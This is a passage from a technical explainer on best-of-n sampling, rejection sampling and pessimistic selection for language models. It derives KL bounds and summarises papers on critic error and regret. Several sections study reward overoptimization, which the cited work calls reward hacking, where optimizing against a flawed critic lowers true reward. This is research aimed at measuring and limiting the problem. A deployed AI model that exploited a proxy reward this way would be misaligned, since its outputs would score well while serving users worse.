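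Even at β = 0, Liu and colleagues applied only moderate selection pressure. The eight selected responses all come from the 64 sampled, so selection makes any response at most eight times as common, and the KL divergence cannot exceed ln 8, about 2.1 nats. The theoretical target at β = 0 is far more extreme because it puts all probability on the highest-scoring response the language model could write.

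### The weight in best-of-n

Let F(y) be the score's quantile: the probability that a random draw from the base model scores no higher than y. Suppose that the base model can write so many different responses that two draws never tie. For y to win as the first of n draws, the other n − 1 must all score lower, which happens with probability F(y)^(n−1). It could equally have been any of the n draws, so

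π_n(y) = π_ref(y) · n · F(y)^(n−1).

With n = 10, the best possible response becomes ten times as common as before, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.9 times as common, and a median response becomes about a fiftieth as common. Responses below about the 77th percentile, where the weight equals 1, become rarer. With n = 100, this threshold rises to about the 95th percentile.

The KL divergence follows from the same weight. A base draw's quantile u is uniform between 0 and 1, and the winner's quantile has density n·u^(n−1). The logarithm of the weight is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. Under the winner's density, ln u averages −1/n, so

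KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For large n, this is about one nat less than ln n. It comes to 1.4 nats for best-of-10, 3.6 for best-of-100 and 5.9 for best-of-1,000.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, use this weight to train a language model that imitates best-of-n with a single draw. They point out that F^(n−1) equals e^((n−1) ln F), so best-of-n also solves the KL-penalised problem, with the log of the quantile as its reward and β = 1/(n − 1). All three rules then share the form π_ref·e^(s/β)/Z:

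| Rule | Score s | β | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact DRS | logit L | 1 | e^L/Z |
| Statistical rejection sampling | reward r | the developer's choice | e^(r/β)/Z |
| Best-of-n | ln F | 1/(n − 1) | n·F^(n−1) |

Sessa and colleagues conjecture that the log-quantile reward makes best-of-n harder to exploit than ordinary RLHF, partly because the reward depends only on rank, so a top-ranked response gains nothing from an absurdly high score. They also note that the logarithm is steep near zero and flat near one, so it penalises bad responses more than it rewards excellent ones. At n = 1,000, the very best response gets only about 2.7 times the weight of one at the 99.9th percentile. Neither property helps when the critic ranks a bad response first.

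### When the KL formula is only an upper bound

The derivation assumed that draws never tie, but short answers often repeat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the usual formula then overstates the KL divergence. They drop the assumption of endless variety and suppose only that different responses have different scores. Let F⁻(y) be the probability that a draw scores strictly below y. The winner scores no higher than y with probability F(y)^n and strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)^n, so the exact probability of returning y is

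π_n(y) = F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

They illustrate the consequence with two equally likely outputs, like the sharp and blurry images in the earlier example. Best-of-10 returns a sharp image 99.9% of the time. Its true KL divergence is 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.40. More draws can't raise the true value above ln 2 ≈ 0.693, because the frequency of sharp images can at most double, but the formula's value keeps growing.

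The formula never underestimates the KL divergence. Sampling from the base model can be described as drawing a uniform number u and returning the response assigned to the interval that contains it, with better responses assigned to higher intervals. Best-of-n then takes the largest of n such numbers. The formula gives the exact KL divergence for the numbers. Converting them into responses merges all the values in an interval, and merging cannot increase the KL divergence between two distributions.

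The gap depends on how probable individual responses are. If no response has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is at most 2n(n − 1)δ too high. At n = 1,000, a δ of one in a billion guarantees a gap below 0.002 nats, and many long answers are rarer than that. But if the top-scoring response has probability ε, the gap eventually grows like ln(nε). When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 9B, a Google language model, for the capital of France, the formula was already noticeably too high at n ≈ 20.

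They also derive a bound that uses the winner's base probability, which a developer can get from the language model. If the winner has probability p, it appears among n draws with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, so best-of-n can raise its probability by at most a factor of (1 − (1 − p)^n)/p. The logarithm of this factor, averaged over winners, is at least the true KL divergence. For the two images and n = 10, the bound is 0.69 nats.

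The correction affects published comparisons. Gao and colleagues calculated their best-of-n distances from the formula, so for some prompts the distribution of selected outputs may have been closer to the base model than their plots indicate. For the same reason, studies that plotted reward against the formula made best-of-n look slightly less efficient than it was.

### Critic score for each nat

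The critic scores the best-of-n winner above a fresh draw from the base model with probability n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to score highest and n of them belong to best-of-n. The probability is slightly lower if draws can tie. Raising n from 10 to 100 increases the win rate from 91% to 99% and adds 2.2 nats of KL divergence from the base model.

Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with drawing responses until one passes a fixed threshold. In Azadi and colleagues' toy experiment, the threshold rule lost 21 of 25 clusters. If one draw in ten passes the threshold, the win rate is 95% and the KL divergence from the base distribution is ln 10, about 2.3 nats. Best-of-19 has the same win rate with a KL divergence of 2.0 nats. The threshold rule needs ten draws on average instead of nineteen, but it moves further from the base distribution.

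They also compare best-of-n with the tilted distribution that gives the highest possible win rate for each value of KL. In an example with three outputs, the two methods assign quite different probabilities, but their curves of win rate against KL almost coincide. Best-of-n is therefore close to the most efficient way to raise the critic's score. All these win rates are based on the critic's own ranking, so they don't measure how much of the gain is true reward.

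### Extra draws and critic noise

Drawing more candidates for each output changes the target of best-of-n because it raises the exponent n − 1, whereas extra draws leave the target of exact DRS unchanged. Sessa and colleagues illustrate this by noting that running best-of-n on the winners of best-of-n is the same as running best-of-n² on the original model. Two rounds of best-of-10 are therefore equivalent to best-of-100, and further rounds move towards the single highest-scoring response.

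The two rules differ most clearly when the generator already matches the real data. An ideal discriminator then has a logit of 0 for every image, so exact DRS accepts everything and best-of-n picks at random. A trained network's logits never tie exactly. Suppose they are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.01, all of it error. DRS turns them into density ratios that nearly all lie between 0.97 and 1.03, and the resulting KL divergence from the generator's distribution is 0.00005 nats. For best-of-1,000 it is 5.9 nats, because best-of-n uses only the order of the logits, so errors of 0.01 have the same effect as errors of 10.

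These errors don't necessarily make any single image worse. But the discriminator always gives the same image the same score, so best-of-1,000 would keep returning images from roughly the top thousandth of its ranking. The developer would lose most of the generator's variety without making the images more realistic.

This restraint in DRS comes from the discriminator as well as the acceptance rule. A discriminator compares the generator's output with a target distribution, so its logits shrink as the two converge. A reward model has no such target, and its scores keep varying however good the language model becomes. Even if those scores were pure Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one point, the target distribution of statistical rejection sampling at β = 0.5 would have a KL divergence of 2 nats from the base model.

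Best-of-n works better when the critic's ranking is right but the gaps between its scores are wrong. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxy reward models after the experiments and noted that this didn't affect best-of-n. In statistical rejection sampling, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. An error in a single score can do even more damage, since overrating one response by 10 points multiplies its weight in the β = 1 target by about 22,000. In best-of-n, a response's weight can't exceed n, however high its score.

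### A rare output with the top score

Suppose the base model produces a bad type of output once in 1,000 draws, and the critic mistakenly scores it above everything else. Best-of-n returns the bad output whenever it appears among the n candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n.

For DRS, the outcome depends on how much the critic overrates the bad output. If that output has probability 0.001 before selection and a weight of w, and every other output has a weight of 1, its share of the target distribution is 0.001w/(0.999 + 0.001w).

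| n, or w | Bad outputs under best-of-n | Bad outputs in the DRS target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 50% |

The columns are nearly equal at first because both rules multiply the frequency of the bad output by about n or w while it remains rare. But the developer chooses n, while w is a property of the critic. Raising n from 10 to 1,000 increases the share of bad outputs from 1% to 63%. With DRS, bad outputs make up 1% of the target if w is 10 and half of it if w is 1,000, and a larger sampling budget doesn't change either share.

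Sampling exactly from that second target would also take about 500 draws for each output kept, because the sampler accepts every bad output but only one in 1,000 of the others. A developer would probably raise the acceptance rate, as Azadi and colleagues did with γ, and this would also reduce the share of bad outputs.

### The budgeted acceptance rule

In optimal budgeted rejection sampling, the capped rule that Verine and colleagues proved optimal, the developer chooses K, the average number of draws per kept output. The rule accepts x with probability

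a(x) = min(c·r(x)/M, 1),

where r is the estimated density ratio and M its maximum. A short search finds the constant c that meets the budget.

1. Draw a batch of outputs and estimate r for each. Rescale the estimates so that they average 1 over the generator's outputs, as true density ratios do.
2. Try a value of c and average min(c·r/M, 1) over the batch.
3. If the average is below 1/K, try a larger c, and if it is above, try a smaller one. Halve the search interval each time until the average matches.
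4. Use this c to accept or reject new outputs.

Selection multiplies each output's frequency by K·a(x). Outputs at the cap become exactly K times as common, the largest increase any rule can achieve with this budget. The others keep their correct proportions to one another. The rule therefore produces too few of only those outputs whose density ratios are too high for the budget, and this is the intuition behind the optimality proof.

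In the example with w = 1,000, suppose the developer accepts 14% of draws, the strictest rate that Azadi and colleagues tried on ImageNet. The rule then accepts every bad output and 13.9% of the others, so bad outputs make up 0.001/0.14, or 0.7%, of those kept, compared with 50% under the exact rule. But the cap has the same effect when the critic is right. If the generator had produced a good kind of image 1,000 times too rarely, the cap would hold that kind to 0.7% as well.

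Verine and colleagues prove two guarantees for the case where the density ratios are accurate. For any given recall, the rule multiplies precision by K, up to the maximum of 1. It also reduces every f-divergence from the real data by at least a fraction (K − 1)/M, or removes it entirely if that fraction reaches 1. The second guarantee is weak for small budgets. With K = 7 and M = 1,000, the guaranteed reduction is only 0.6%.

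The rule predates the proof. Verine and colleagues credit it to a 2018 paper by Aditya Grover and colleagues, who called it a natural approximation but gave no theoretical argument for it. In *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs*, Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues (2021) applied the same capped rule to text from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Their targets came from explicit requirements, not from human preferences. One target required every passage to contain the word "Wikileaks", and another required all generated biographies to describe scientists, half of them women.

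They emphasise that the capped rule works even when M is infinite. Their simplest example uses two Poisson distributions, which assign probabilities to the counts 0, 1, 2 and so on. The base has a mean of 10 and the target a mean of 11. The density ratio at count x is e^(−1)·1.1^x, which grows without limit, so exact rejection sampling is impossible. But very high counts are so rare that the cap hardly matters. When the rule accepts one draw in four, the total variation distance from the target (the largest difference in probability for any event) is below 0.0001.

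Eikema and colleagues also prove that this distance is never more than the target's total probability for outputs above the cap. A developer can estimate that probability from samples and decide whether a larger budget is worthwhile. In the example with w = 1,000, the probability is 50%, and the capped rule's actual distance from its target is almost as large, at 0.49. The sampler has failed by this measure, although it returns far fewer bad outputs than a perfect sampler would. The diagnostic measures how well the sampler follows the critic, so it can't show whether the critic is right.

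### The pressure each experiment applied

An acceptance rate of 1/K limits the density ratio to K and the KL divergence to ln K, so the image and text experiments can be compared on one scale. The table gives the largest density ratio and KL divergence that each experiment could have reached.

| Experiment | Largest density ratio, at most | KL divergence in nats, at most |
|---|---|---|
| DRS on ImageNet, 14% accepted | 7.1 | 1.97 |
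| Statistical rejection sampling, 8 of 64 | 8 | 2.1 |
| WebGPT, best-of-64 | 64 | 3.2 |
| Gao and colleagues, n = 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.9 |
| Gao and colleagues, n = 60,000 | 60,000 | 10.0 |

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different optimisation methods, because a model can change in ways that increase KL without increasing either reward. This concern applies less here, because exact rejection sampling and best-of-n both weight samples by the critic's score alone. The two rules still weight scores differently, so the largest density ratio is also worth comparing.

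The strictest DRS experiment on ImageNet applied mild selection by both measures. It had about the same KL divergence as best-of-18 and about the same density ratio as best-of-7. Azadi and colleagues never tested DRS in the range where Gao and colleagues looked for a decline.

Testing it there would take a great many images. A rejection sampler that moves 5.9 nats from its generator, as best-of-1,000 can, can keep at most about one draw in 370, so it would need more than 18 million images to produce a test set of 50,000. Matching best-of-60,000 would take at least 22,000 draws for every image kept.

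## Rejection sampling as a remedy for best-of-n, 2025

Beirami and colleagues measured best-of-n by the critic's own ranking, so their results don't show how much true reward a developer gains when that ranking is partly wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove bounds on true reward for a critic with a known average error. They also propose replacing best-of-n with a form of rejection sampling whose target distribution stays fixed as the number of draws grows.

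### Critic error and coverage

The analysis treats one prompt at a time. Each response y has a true reward r*(y) and a critic's score r̂(y), both between 0 and a maximum R_max. Huang and colleagues measure the critic's error by its mean square over the base model's ordinary outputs:

ε² = E_ref[(r̂(y) − r*(y))²].

This average does not show how the errors are spread across responses. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.01. One critic with this ε might be off by 0.01 on every response. Another might be exactly right on 9,999 responses out of 10,000 and give the last one, whose true reward is 0, a score of 1.

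The analysis also needs something to compare a selection rule with. Huang and colleagues use a comparator, a distribution q that earns a high true reward and that the developer doesn't know. A rule's regret is the average true reward under q minus the average true reward of the responses the rule returns. How hard it is to compete with q depends on how often the base model produces the responses that q favours, which they measure by the coverage coefficient

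C(q) = E_q[q(y)/π_ref(y)].

A high coefficient C means poor coverage. For example, if a tenth of the base model's answers are correct and q returns only those, in their original proportions, the density ratio is 10 for every correct answer, so C = 10.

C averages the density ratio, whereas the KL divergence averages its logarithm, so a few very large ratios raise C far more. In the earlier example, selection raised the probability of one rare output from one in a million to one in a hundred. The KL divergence was below 0.1 nats, but C was about 101.

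No selection rule can fully avoid regret caused by the critic's error. For any rule and any coefficient C of at least 16 that the base model allows, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the regret is at least ¼·√(C·ε²). The critic in this case gives every response the same score, and the true rewards differ slightly from that score in whichever direction most increases the rule's regret.

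### Rejection sampling with a limited number of draws

The bound for best-of-n depends on an earlier result about rejection sampling. The textbook method requires a finite largest density ratio M and may take any number of draws. In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) asked how closely the distribution of one draw, selected from n draws from a base distribution, can match the target when M need not be finite.

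Their answer is to truncate. The sampler picks a finite M even though some density ratios r exceed it, and gives up on representing those outputs in full. Huang and colleagues use the version that accepts a draw with probability min(r/M, 1), the same capped form that Verine and colleagues and Eikema and colleagues used. The target probability that the cap cuts off is

E_M = E_ref[max(r − M, 0)].

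After n draws, the total variation distance from the target is at most E_M + ½·exp(−n(1 − E_M)/M). The exponential term accounts for the chance that the sampler accepts nothing. Because E_M is at most C/M, setting M = C/δ and drawing about M·ln(1/δ) times keeps the distance to about δ. For C = 10 and δ = 0.1, this means M = 100 and about 230 draws.

A bound on the KL divergence gives a much weaker guarantee. Block and Polyanskiy show that the number of draws can then grow like e^(KL/δ). For a KL divergence of ln 10 (about 2.3 nats) and the same δ, e^(KL/δ) is ten billion.

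They also prove that no other way of choosing among the draws does essentially better in the worst case. Selecting one of n draws makes an output at most n times as likely as before, so under any rule the distance from the target is at least E_n. In the earlier example, a bad output with a base probability of 0.001 made up half of the target. With seven draws, every rule remains at least 0.5 − 7 × 0.001 ≈ 0.49 from the target, which is the distance the capped rule reached.

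### The regret of best-of-n

For n above a multiple of C·ln(R_max/ε), Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of best-of-n is at most a constant times

R_max·C·ln(R_max/ε)/n + √(n·ε²).

The first term falls in proportion to C/n as more draws make a good candidate more likely. The second grows in proportion to the square root of n times the critic's error.

The proof has best-of-n compete with an imaginary rejection sampler that knows q and chooses from the same n candidates.

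1. By the truncation result, the imaginary sampler's responses nearly follow q, and what it loses by truncation and by running out of draws gives the first term.
2. Best-of-n picks the candidate with the highest score, so by the critic's measure it does at least as well as the imaginary sampler on every batch.
3. The critic's measure may overstate the true reward. Under any distribution π, the average size of the critic's error is at most √(C(π)·ε²), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Best-of-n never makes a response more than n times as likely, so its own coefficient is at most n, which gives the second term.

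The theorem does not specify its constants. If we set them to 1 and take C = 10, ε = 0.01 and R_max = 1, the bound behaves as follows.

| n | Too few candidates | Critic's error | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 440 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The bound is smallest near n = 440. At n = 10,000 it guarantees nothing, since regret can't exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The true constants would change these numbers, but the bound would still fall and then rise.

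### Worst cases and typical cases

Huang and colleagues show that the rise in regret and the height of its minimum come from best-of-n itself, not from the method of proof. For any ε up to 1/4 and any n above a small constant, they construct a base model, a critic and a true reward for which best-of-n has a regret of about √(n·ε²), up to logarithmic factors, even though good responses are common. They also prove that for every n there is a case with a regret of about ε^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is 0.046 at ε = 0.01, while the limit that applies to every rule is proportional to ε.

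These statements describe the worst case, which can change with n. For a given n and a fixed mean squared error, a critic does the most damage by overrating about one response in n by √n·ε. At n = 100, that is one response in 100 overrated by 0.1, and at n = 10,000, it is one in 10,000 overrated by a full point. The two critics described above show how much the pattern of errors matters. With the critic that is off by 0.01 everywhere, best-of-n always picks a response within 0.02 of the best candidate, however large n becomes. The critic with one disastrous error does little harm at n = 100, where the worthless response appears among the candidates 1% of the time, but at n = 10,000 it appears 63% of the time.

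The theorems prove that a developer who knows only C and ε cannot choose an n that is safe in every case and achieves the best possible regret. They don't prove that best-of-n fails on a typical prompt, or that a developer who can check true rewards couldn't find a good n. The curves that Gao and colleagues measured also suggest a milder decline. In their law, the loss grows with the KL divergence, and so roughly with ln n, while in the worst case it grows with √n.

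Best-of-n does much better when no single density ratio is far above the average. Let C_∞ be the largest density ratio of q to the base model. Huang and colleagues prove that the regret is then at most a constant times

R_max·exp(−n/C_∞) + √(n·ε²).

The first term now shrinks exponentially, so n can stay small. With C_∞ = 10 and the other values as before, 46 draws give a bound of about 0.08. Up to a logarithmic factor, this bound has the same form as the limit that applies to every rule. It suits tasks with right and wrong answers, because the natural comparator returns the correct answers in their original proportions, so all its density ratios are equal. With graded rewards, a comparator may give far more weight to a few excellent responses than to good ones, and C_∞ can then be exponentially larger than C.

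In best-of-n sampling, n sets both the number of candidates and the limit on selection pressure, because no response can become more than n times as likely as before. A developer who wants more candidates therefore has to accept a looser limit. When C_∞ is small, one value of n can provide enough candidates and keep the limit tight, but when a few density ratios are very large, the n needed to find the best responses also makes the critic's rare errors more likely to determine which response is selected.

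### A target with a chi-squared penalty

Huang and colleagues' algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, gives the two jobs to separate parameters. It aims at the distribution p that maximises

E_p[r̂(y)] − β·χ²(p ‖ π_ref),

where the chi-squared divergence is χ²(p ‖ π_ref) = ½·E_ref[(p/π_ref − 1)²] = ½·(C(p) − 1). This is the KL-penalised objective of RLHF with a different penalty. The critic's average error under p can be as large as √(C(p)·ε²), so a penalty on C(p) discourages exactly those distributions under which the scores might be badly inflated. The name comes from "pessimism in the face of uncertainty", a principle from reinforcement learning on fixed data, which favours caution where the data say little about the reward.

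To find the solution, write w(y) for the density ratio p(y)/π_ref(y). Setting the derivative of the objective to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to 1, makes w a straight-line function of the score, and a negative weight becomes zero:

w(y) = max((r̂(y) − λ)/β, 0).

The constant λ normalises the distribution, so that w averages 1 over the base model's outputs. It is also a threshold. Responses that score below λ never appear, and above λ the weight rises linearly with the score.

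With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential weight from a KL penalty can reach about 22,000, while the chi-squared weight is at most 11. Huang and colleagues object that the density ratio of the KL-penalised target, which Liu and colleagues sample from, can grow exponentially as β shrinks, and therefore so can the number of draws needed. They also object that for some problems no choice of β achieves the best possible regret.

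### The algorithm step by step

InferenceTimePessimism takes a prompt, a value of β and a number of draws n.

1. Draw n responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the λ for which max((r̂ − λ)/β, 0) averages 1 over these n responses.
3. Set M = (R_max − λ)/β, the largest weight that any response could have.
4. Draw n new responses, and accept each one with probability min(w/M, 1).
5. Return the first accepted response. If the sampler accepts none, return one more draw from the base model.

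Step 2 is quick because the algorithm can sort the scores. It starts by assuming that every response has a positive weight, solves for λ, drops the lowest-scoring response if its score is below λ, and repeats. For example, four responses might score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, with β = 0.1. With all four included, λ is 0.4, so the response scoring 0.2 drops out. With three, λ is 0.47, so the response scoring 0.3 drops out. With two, λ is 0.55, and both remaining scores are above it. The weights are 3.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which average 1.

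If the base model produced only these four responses, equally often, the target would give the highest-scoring one a probability of 87.5% and the second 12.5%. With β = 1, λ falls to −0.5 and the probabilities become 35%, 27.5%, 20% and 17.5%. A large β therefore keeps the target close to the base model, and a very small β leaves only the highest-scoring response.

In step 4, the acceptance probability simplifies to (r̂ − λ)/(R_max − λ). It rises linearly from 0 at the threshold to 1 at the maximum score, and the cap has no effect as long as no score exceeds R_max. In the example with β = 0.1, the best response is accepted 78% of the time and the second 11%.

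The sampler accepts about one draw in M, so the chance that none of n draws is accepted is roughly e^(−n/M). Increasing n makes that failure rarer and the estimate of λ more accurate, but it doesn't change the target distribution, whose density ratios stay below M for any n. The developer can therefore raise n as far as the computing budget allows and use β to control the optimization pressure.

The algorithm depends on the scale of the scores, like statistical rejection sampling and unlike best-of-n. But a single large scoring error distorts sampling less than it would under the exponential weight. At β = 1, overrating one rare response by 10 points adds only 10 to its weight.

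For n above a multiple of (R_max/β)·ln(R_max/(β·ε)), Huang and colleagues bound the regret by a constant times

√(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β.

The middle term is the regret from staying too close to the base model, and the last is the regret from relying too much on the critic. Choosing β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal, and the regret then matches, up to a constant, the limit that applies to every rule. With C = 10, ε = 0.01 and constants of 1, β is about 0.003 and the algorithm needs about 3,300 draws. Its bound is about 0.095, compared with 0.59 for best-of-n with the same number of draws.

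A developer still has to find β, and its ideal value depends on C and ε, which are usually unknown. In the same example, a β ten times too large or too small raises the bound to 0.35, slightly worse than best-of-n at its ideal n. The guarantee also allows true reward to fall as n grows. Huang and colleagues note that a run that starts out better than the bound may decline towards it, but can't end up worse than it.

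Every rule, not just this algorithm, needs at least about 1/ε draws to reach the best possible regret in all cases. Huang and colleagues prove that any rule with fewer draws has a regret of at least about 1/n in some case.

### The open question from 2018

Azadi and colleagues left for future work the question of how much an approximate discriminator harms rejection sampling. Block and Polyanskiy address a related question, limiting the number of draws but assuming that the sampler knows the true density ratio. Huang and colleagues allow the critic to be wrong, but they measure success by average reward, whereas DRS is meant to reproduce a whole distribution. By that measure, a rule that returned the same excellent response every time would have no regret, and a hard threshold would not be penalised for the 21 clusters it lost in the experiment with 25 Gaussians.

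DRS does have a simple bound if the discriminator's error is measured on the density ratio itself. If the estimated ratio is off by η on average over the generator's images, and the generator can produce every real image, then exact rejection sampling with that estimate produces a distribution within total variation distance η of the real data. Errors in the individual ratios contribute at most η/2 to this distance, and renormalising adds at most another η/2.

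In practice η is hard to keep small, because a discriminator estimates the logarithm of the ratio. If an image's true ratio is 1,000, an error of 1 in its logit changes the estimated ratio by up to about 1,700. The bound also doesn't account for the shift γ, which moves the target. The theory of 2023 and 2025 therefore answers much of the question for a critic that scores single responses, but less of it for a discriminator that must preserve variety.

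### Experiments on right-or-wrong questions

Huang and colleagues compared the two rules mainly on questions with checkable answers: about 1,000 school word problems from GSM8K, 512 harder problems from MATH, and about 200 college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. The true reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The base models were five open language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Four reward models served as critics. The smallest, OASST, has 1.4 billion parameters, and the largest, ArmoRM, builds on Llama-3-8B.

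For each prompt, they drew about 20,000 responses once and simulated 50 runs by resampling from them. They departed from the algorithm by using the same draws to estimate λ and to accept or reject responses, and by returning the best-of-n winner when the sampler accepted nothing.

On GSM8K with OASST as the critic, the accuracy of best-of-n first rose with n and then fell, while the critic's score kept climbing. This is overoptimization measured against correct answers, not against a gold model that might share the critic's mistakes. With a tuned β, InferenceTimePessimism kept improving as n grew, and the critic's score levelled off.

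The table gives the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy relative to the base model without selection. In each cell, the first figure is for InferenceTimePessimism with the best β, and the second is for best-of-8,192.

| Base model | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | 0.3 / −3.1 | 1.3 / 1.2 | 5.4 / 5.7 | 4.8 / 5.9 |
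| Mistral-7B | 4.2 / −12.1 | 25.4 / 22.5 | 57.3 / 58.3 | 53.2 / 63.7 |
| Llama-3-3B | 5.2 / −4.4 | 14.4 / 11.5 | 27.5 / 27.4 | 29.7 / 30.5 |

With the weakest critic, best-of-8,192 made every base model less accurate than it was without selection. InferenceTimePessimism prevented this but gained little, as one would expect from a critic with so little useful information. With Llama-RM, the two methods performed about equally. With ArmoRM, best-of-n was more accurate on all four models, and its lead of more than 10 points on Mistral-7B was far larger than the standard errors of about 1.8.

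Results on MATH depended more on the base model. For Mistral-7B with OASST, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 20%, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 10%. With ArmoRM, best-of-n raised accuracy by 102% and InferenceTimePessimism by 91%. On the two Phi-3 models with ArmoRM, InferenceTimePessimism had larger gains than best-of-n (27% against 22% on Phi-3-Mini, and 13% against 8% on Phi-3-Small), though the standard errors were about 4 points. With OASST, both methods raised Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by about 3% and lowered Phi-3-Small's. The MMLU sets are too small to show which method is better in most comparisons.

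Huang and colleagues examined the scores for one GSM8K problem to see why the critics differed so much. Under ArmoRM, the highest-scoring wrong answer scored below the highest-scoring correct one, so best-of-n would always answer that problem correctly once n was large enough, and a more cautious method would not help. They acknowledge that their algorithm may be too conservative when the critic already scores responses far below their true reward.

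The comparison in the table also favours InferenceTimePessimism because β was tuned and n was not. Best-of-8,192 corresponds to about 8 nats, well beyond the best-of-64 that Nakano and colleagues chose for their largest model. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-n with a properly tuned n performs about as well as their algorithm. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) interpret the same experiments as mostly favouring tuned best-of-n, in accuracy or in the number of draws, and argue that win rate is often a better measure than average reward. Block co-wrote both papers.

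The experiments do indicate that InferenceTimePessimism tolerates a large budget better than best-of-n. On Mistral-7B, it overoptimized less over a fairly wide range of β, although avoiding overoptimization entirely usually took some tuning. Its accuracy also dipped at very small β. Huang and colleagues attribute this to their fallback, since the algorithm rarely accepts a response when β is small and so returns the best-of-n winner more often.

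Huang and colleagues suspect that the two rules performed alike because the answers were simply right or wrong, which makes C equal to C_∞ and best-of-n nearly optimal. They expect a larger difference if graders also judged the reasoning, such as whether a proof is correct. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves a strict advantage for pessimistic selection with graded rewards, but in a simplified setting where responses follow a normal distribution and reward is a linear function of them. Huang and colleagues ran only one experiment that went beyond right and wrong answers, using 128 open-ended requests from AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With five simulated runs per request instead of 50, the results were too noisy to tell the two rules apart.

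## How much selection to apply, 2025 to 2026

In the worst cases that Huang and colleagues construct, the developer knows only the critic's average error and the base model's coverage. Many developers can also have people or a stronger model judge a sample of responses, then look for the n at which true reward peaks. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, study when such a peak exists and how to find it.

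### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues consider selection rules with one parameter, such as n in best-of-n. Raising the parameter increases both the average proxy reward and the KL divergence from the base model. Reward hacking, their term for overoptimization, occurs if true reward falls once the parameter passes some value, which they call the hacking threshold.

They replace each proxy score with its quantile u, so draws from the base model spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let r(u) be the average true reward of responses at quantile u. Since the best-of-n winner's quantile has density n·u^(n−1), the average true reward is

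R(n) = ∫ r(u)·n·u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1.

In their toy example, r(u) is proportional to u^12·(1 − u), scaled so that its maximum is 1. Quality rises with the critic's ranking up to about the 92nd percentile, then falls to zero at the top. R is 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12, 0.27 at n = 100 and 0.03 at n = 1,000. The hacking threshold is therefore about n = 12, or 1.6 nats.

### Four patterns

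The central theorem of Khalaf and colleagues holds that R either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. It assumes that the true reward is bounded and that a higher setting always shifts probability up the critic's ranking, which is true of best-of-n. That leaves four possible patterns:

- True reward keeps rising.
- It rises and then falls, which is reward hacking.
- It falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking.
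- It falls from the start.

Hacking is only one of these four patterns, although the theorem is called "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". A critic that ranks every response correctly produces the first pattern, however large n is.

The shape of r determines which pattern occurs. When n is very large, the winner comes from the top of the ranking, so R eventually falls if quality declines there. Going from one draw to two changes R by twice the covariance between r and u, so the second draw helps if the critic's ranking correlates positively with quality among ordinary responses. Hacking thus requires a critic whose ranking is right overall but wrong at the top. Khalaf and colleagues instead predict the start of the curve from the slope of r at the bottom of the ranking. This test fails on their own toy example, where the slope is zero at the bottom and negative at the top. Their table lists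 that combination under immediate decline, but R rises until n = 12.

The theorem is too strong. Suppose the true reward is 1 for responses in the bottom half of the critic's ranking and for those between the 99th and 99.9th percentiles, and 0 for all others. Then R(n) = 0.5^n + 0.999^n − 0.99^n, which is 0.51 at n = 1, 0.08 at n = 5, 0.70 at n = 250 and 0.007 at n = 5,000. This curve has two turning points. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with n. For best-of-n, the conclusion holds if r has at most one turning point, because R cannot cross any level more often than r does. This condition is plausible for many critics, but a developer would have to check it.

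### Soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-n is the rule that Deng and colleagues used to resample text drafts, with an adjustable strength λ. It returns response i out of n with probability

e^(λ·r_i) / Σ_j e^(λ·r_j),

where r_i is the critic's score. At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows it approaches best-of-n. In the earlier example of three drafts, where λ was 1, the best draft won 67% of the time. Its chance falls to 44% at λ = 0.3 and rises to 95% at λ = 3. A developer can therefore draw many candidates and still select gently, at the cost of having two settings to choose.

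Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues introduce, has only one setting. It draws a number n′ from a Poisson distribution with mean μ and then runs best-of-(n′ + 1), so it uses μ + 1 draws on average. The first draw falls below quantile u with probability u, and all the extra draws do so with probability e^(−μ(1−u)). Multiplying the two and differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

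(1 + μu)·e^(−μ(1−u)).

This is nearly an exponential function of u, so best-of-Poisson is close to the tilted distribution with weight e^(λu). When Khalaf and colleagues gave the two distributions the same average quantile, best-of-Poisson was never more than 0.007 nats further from the base model.

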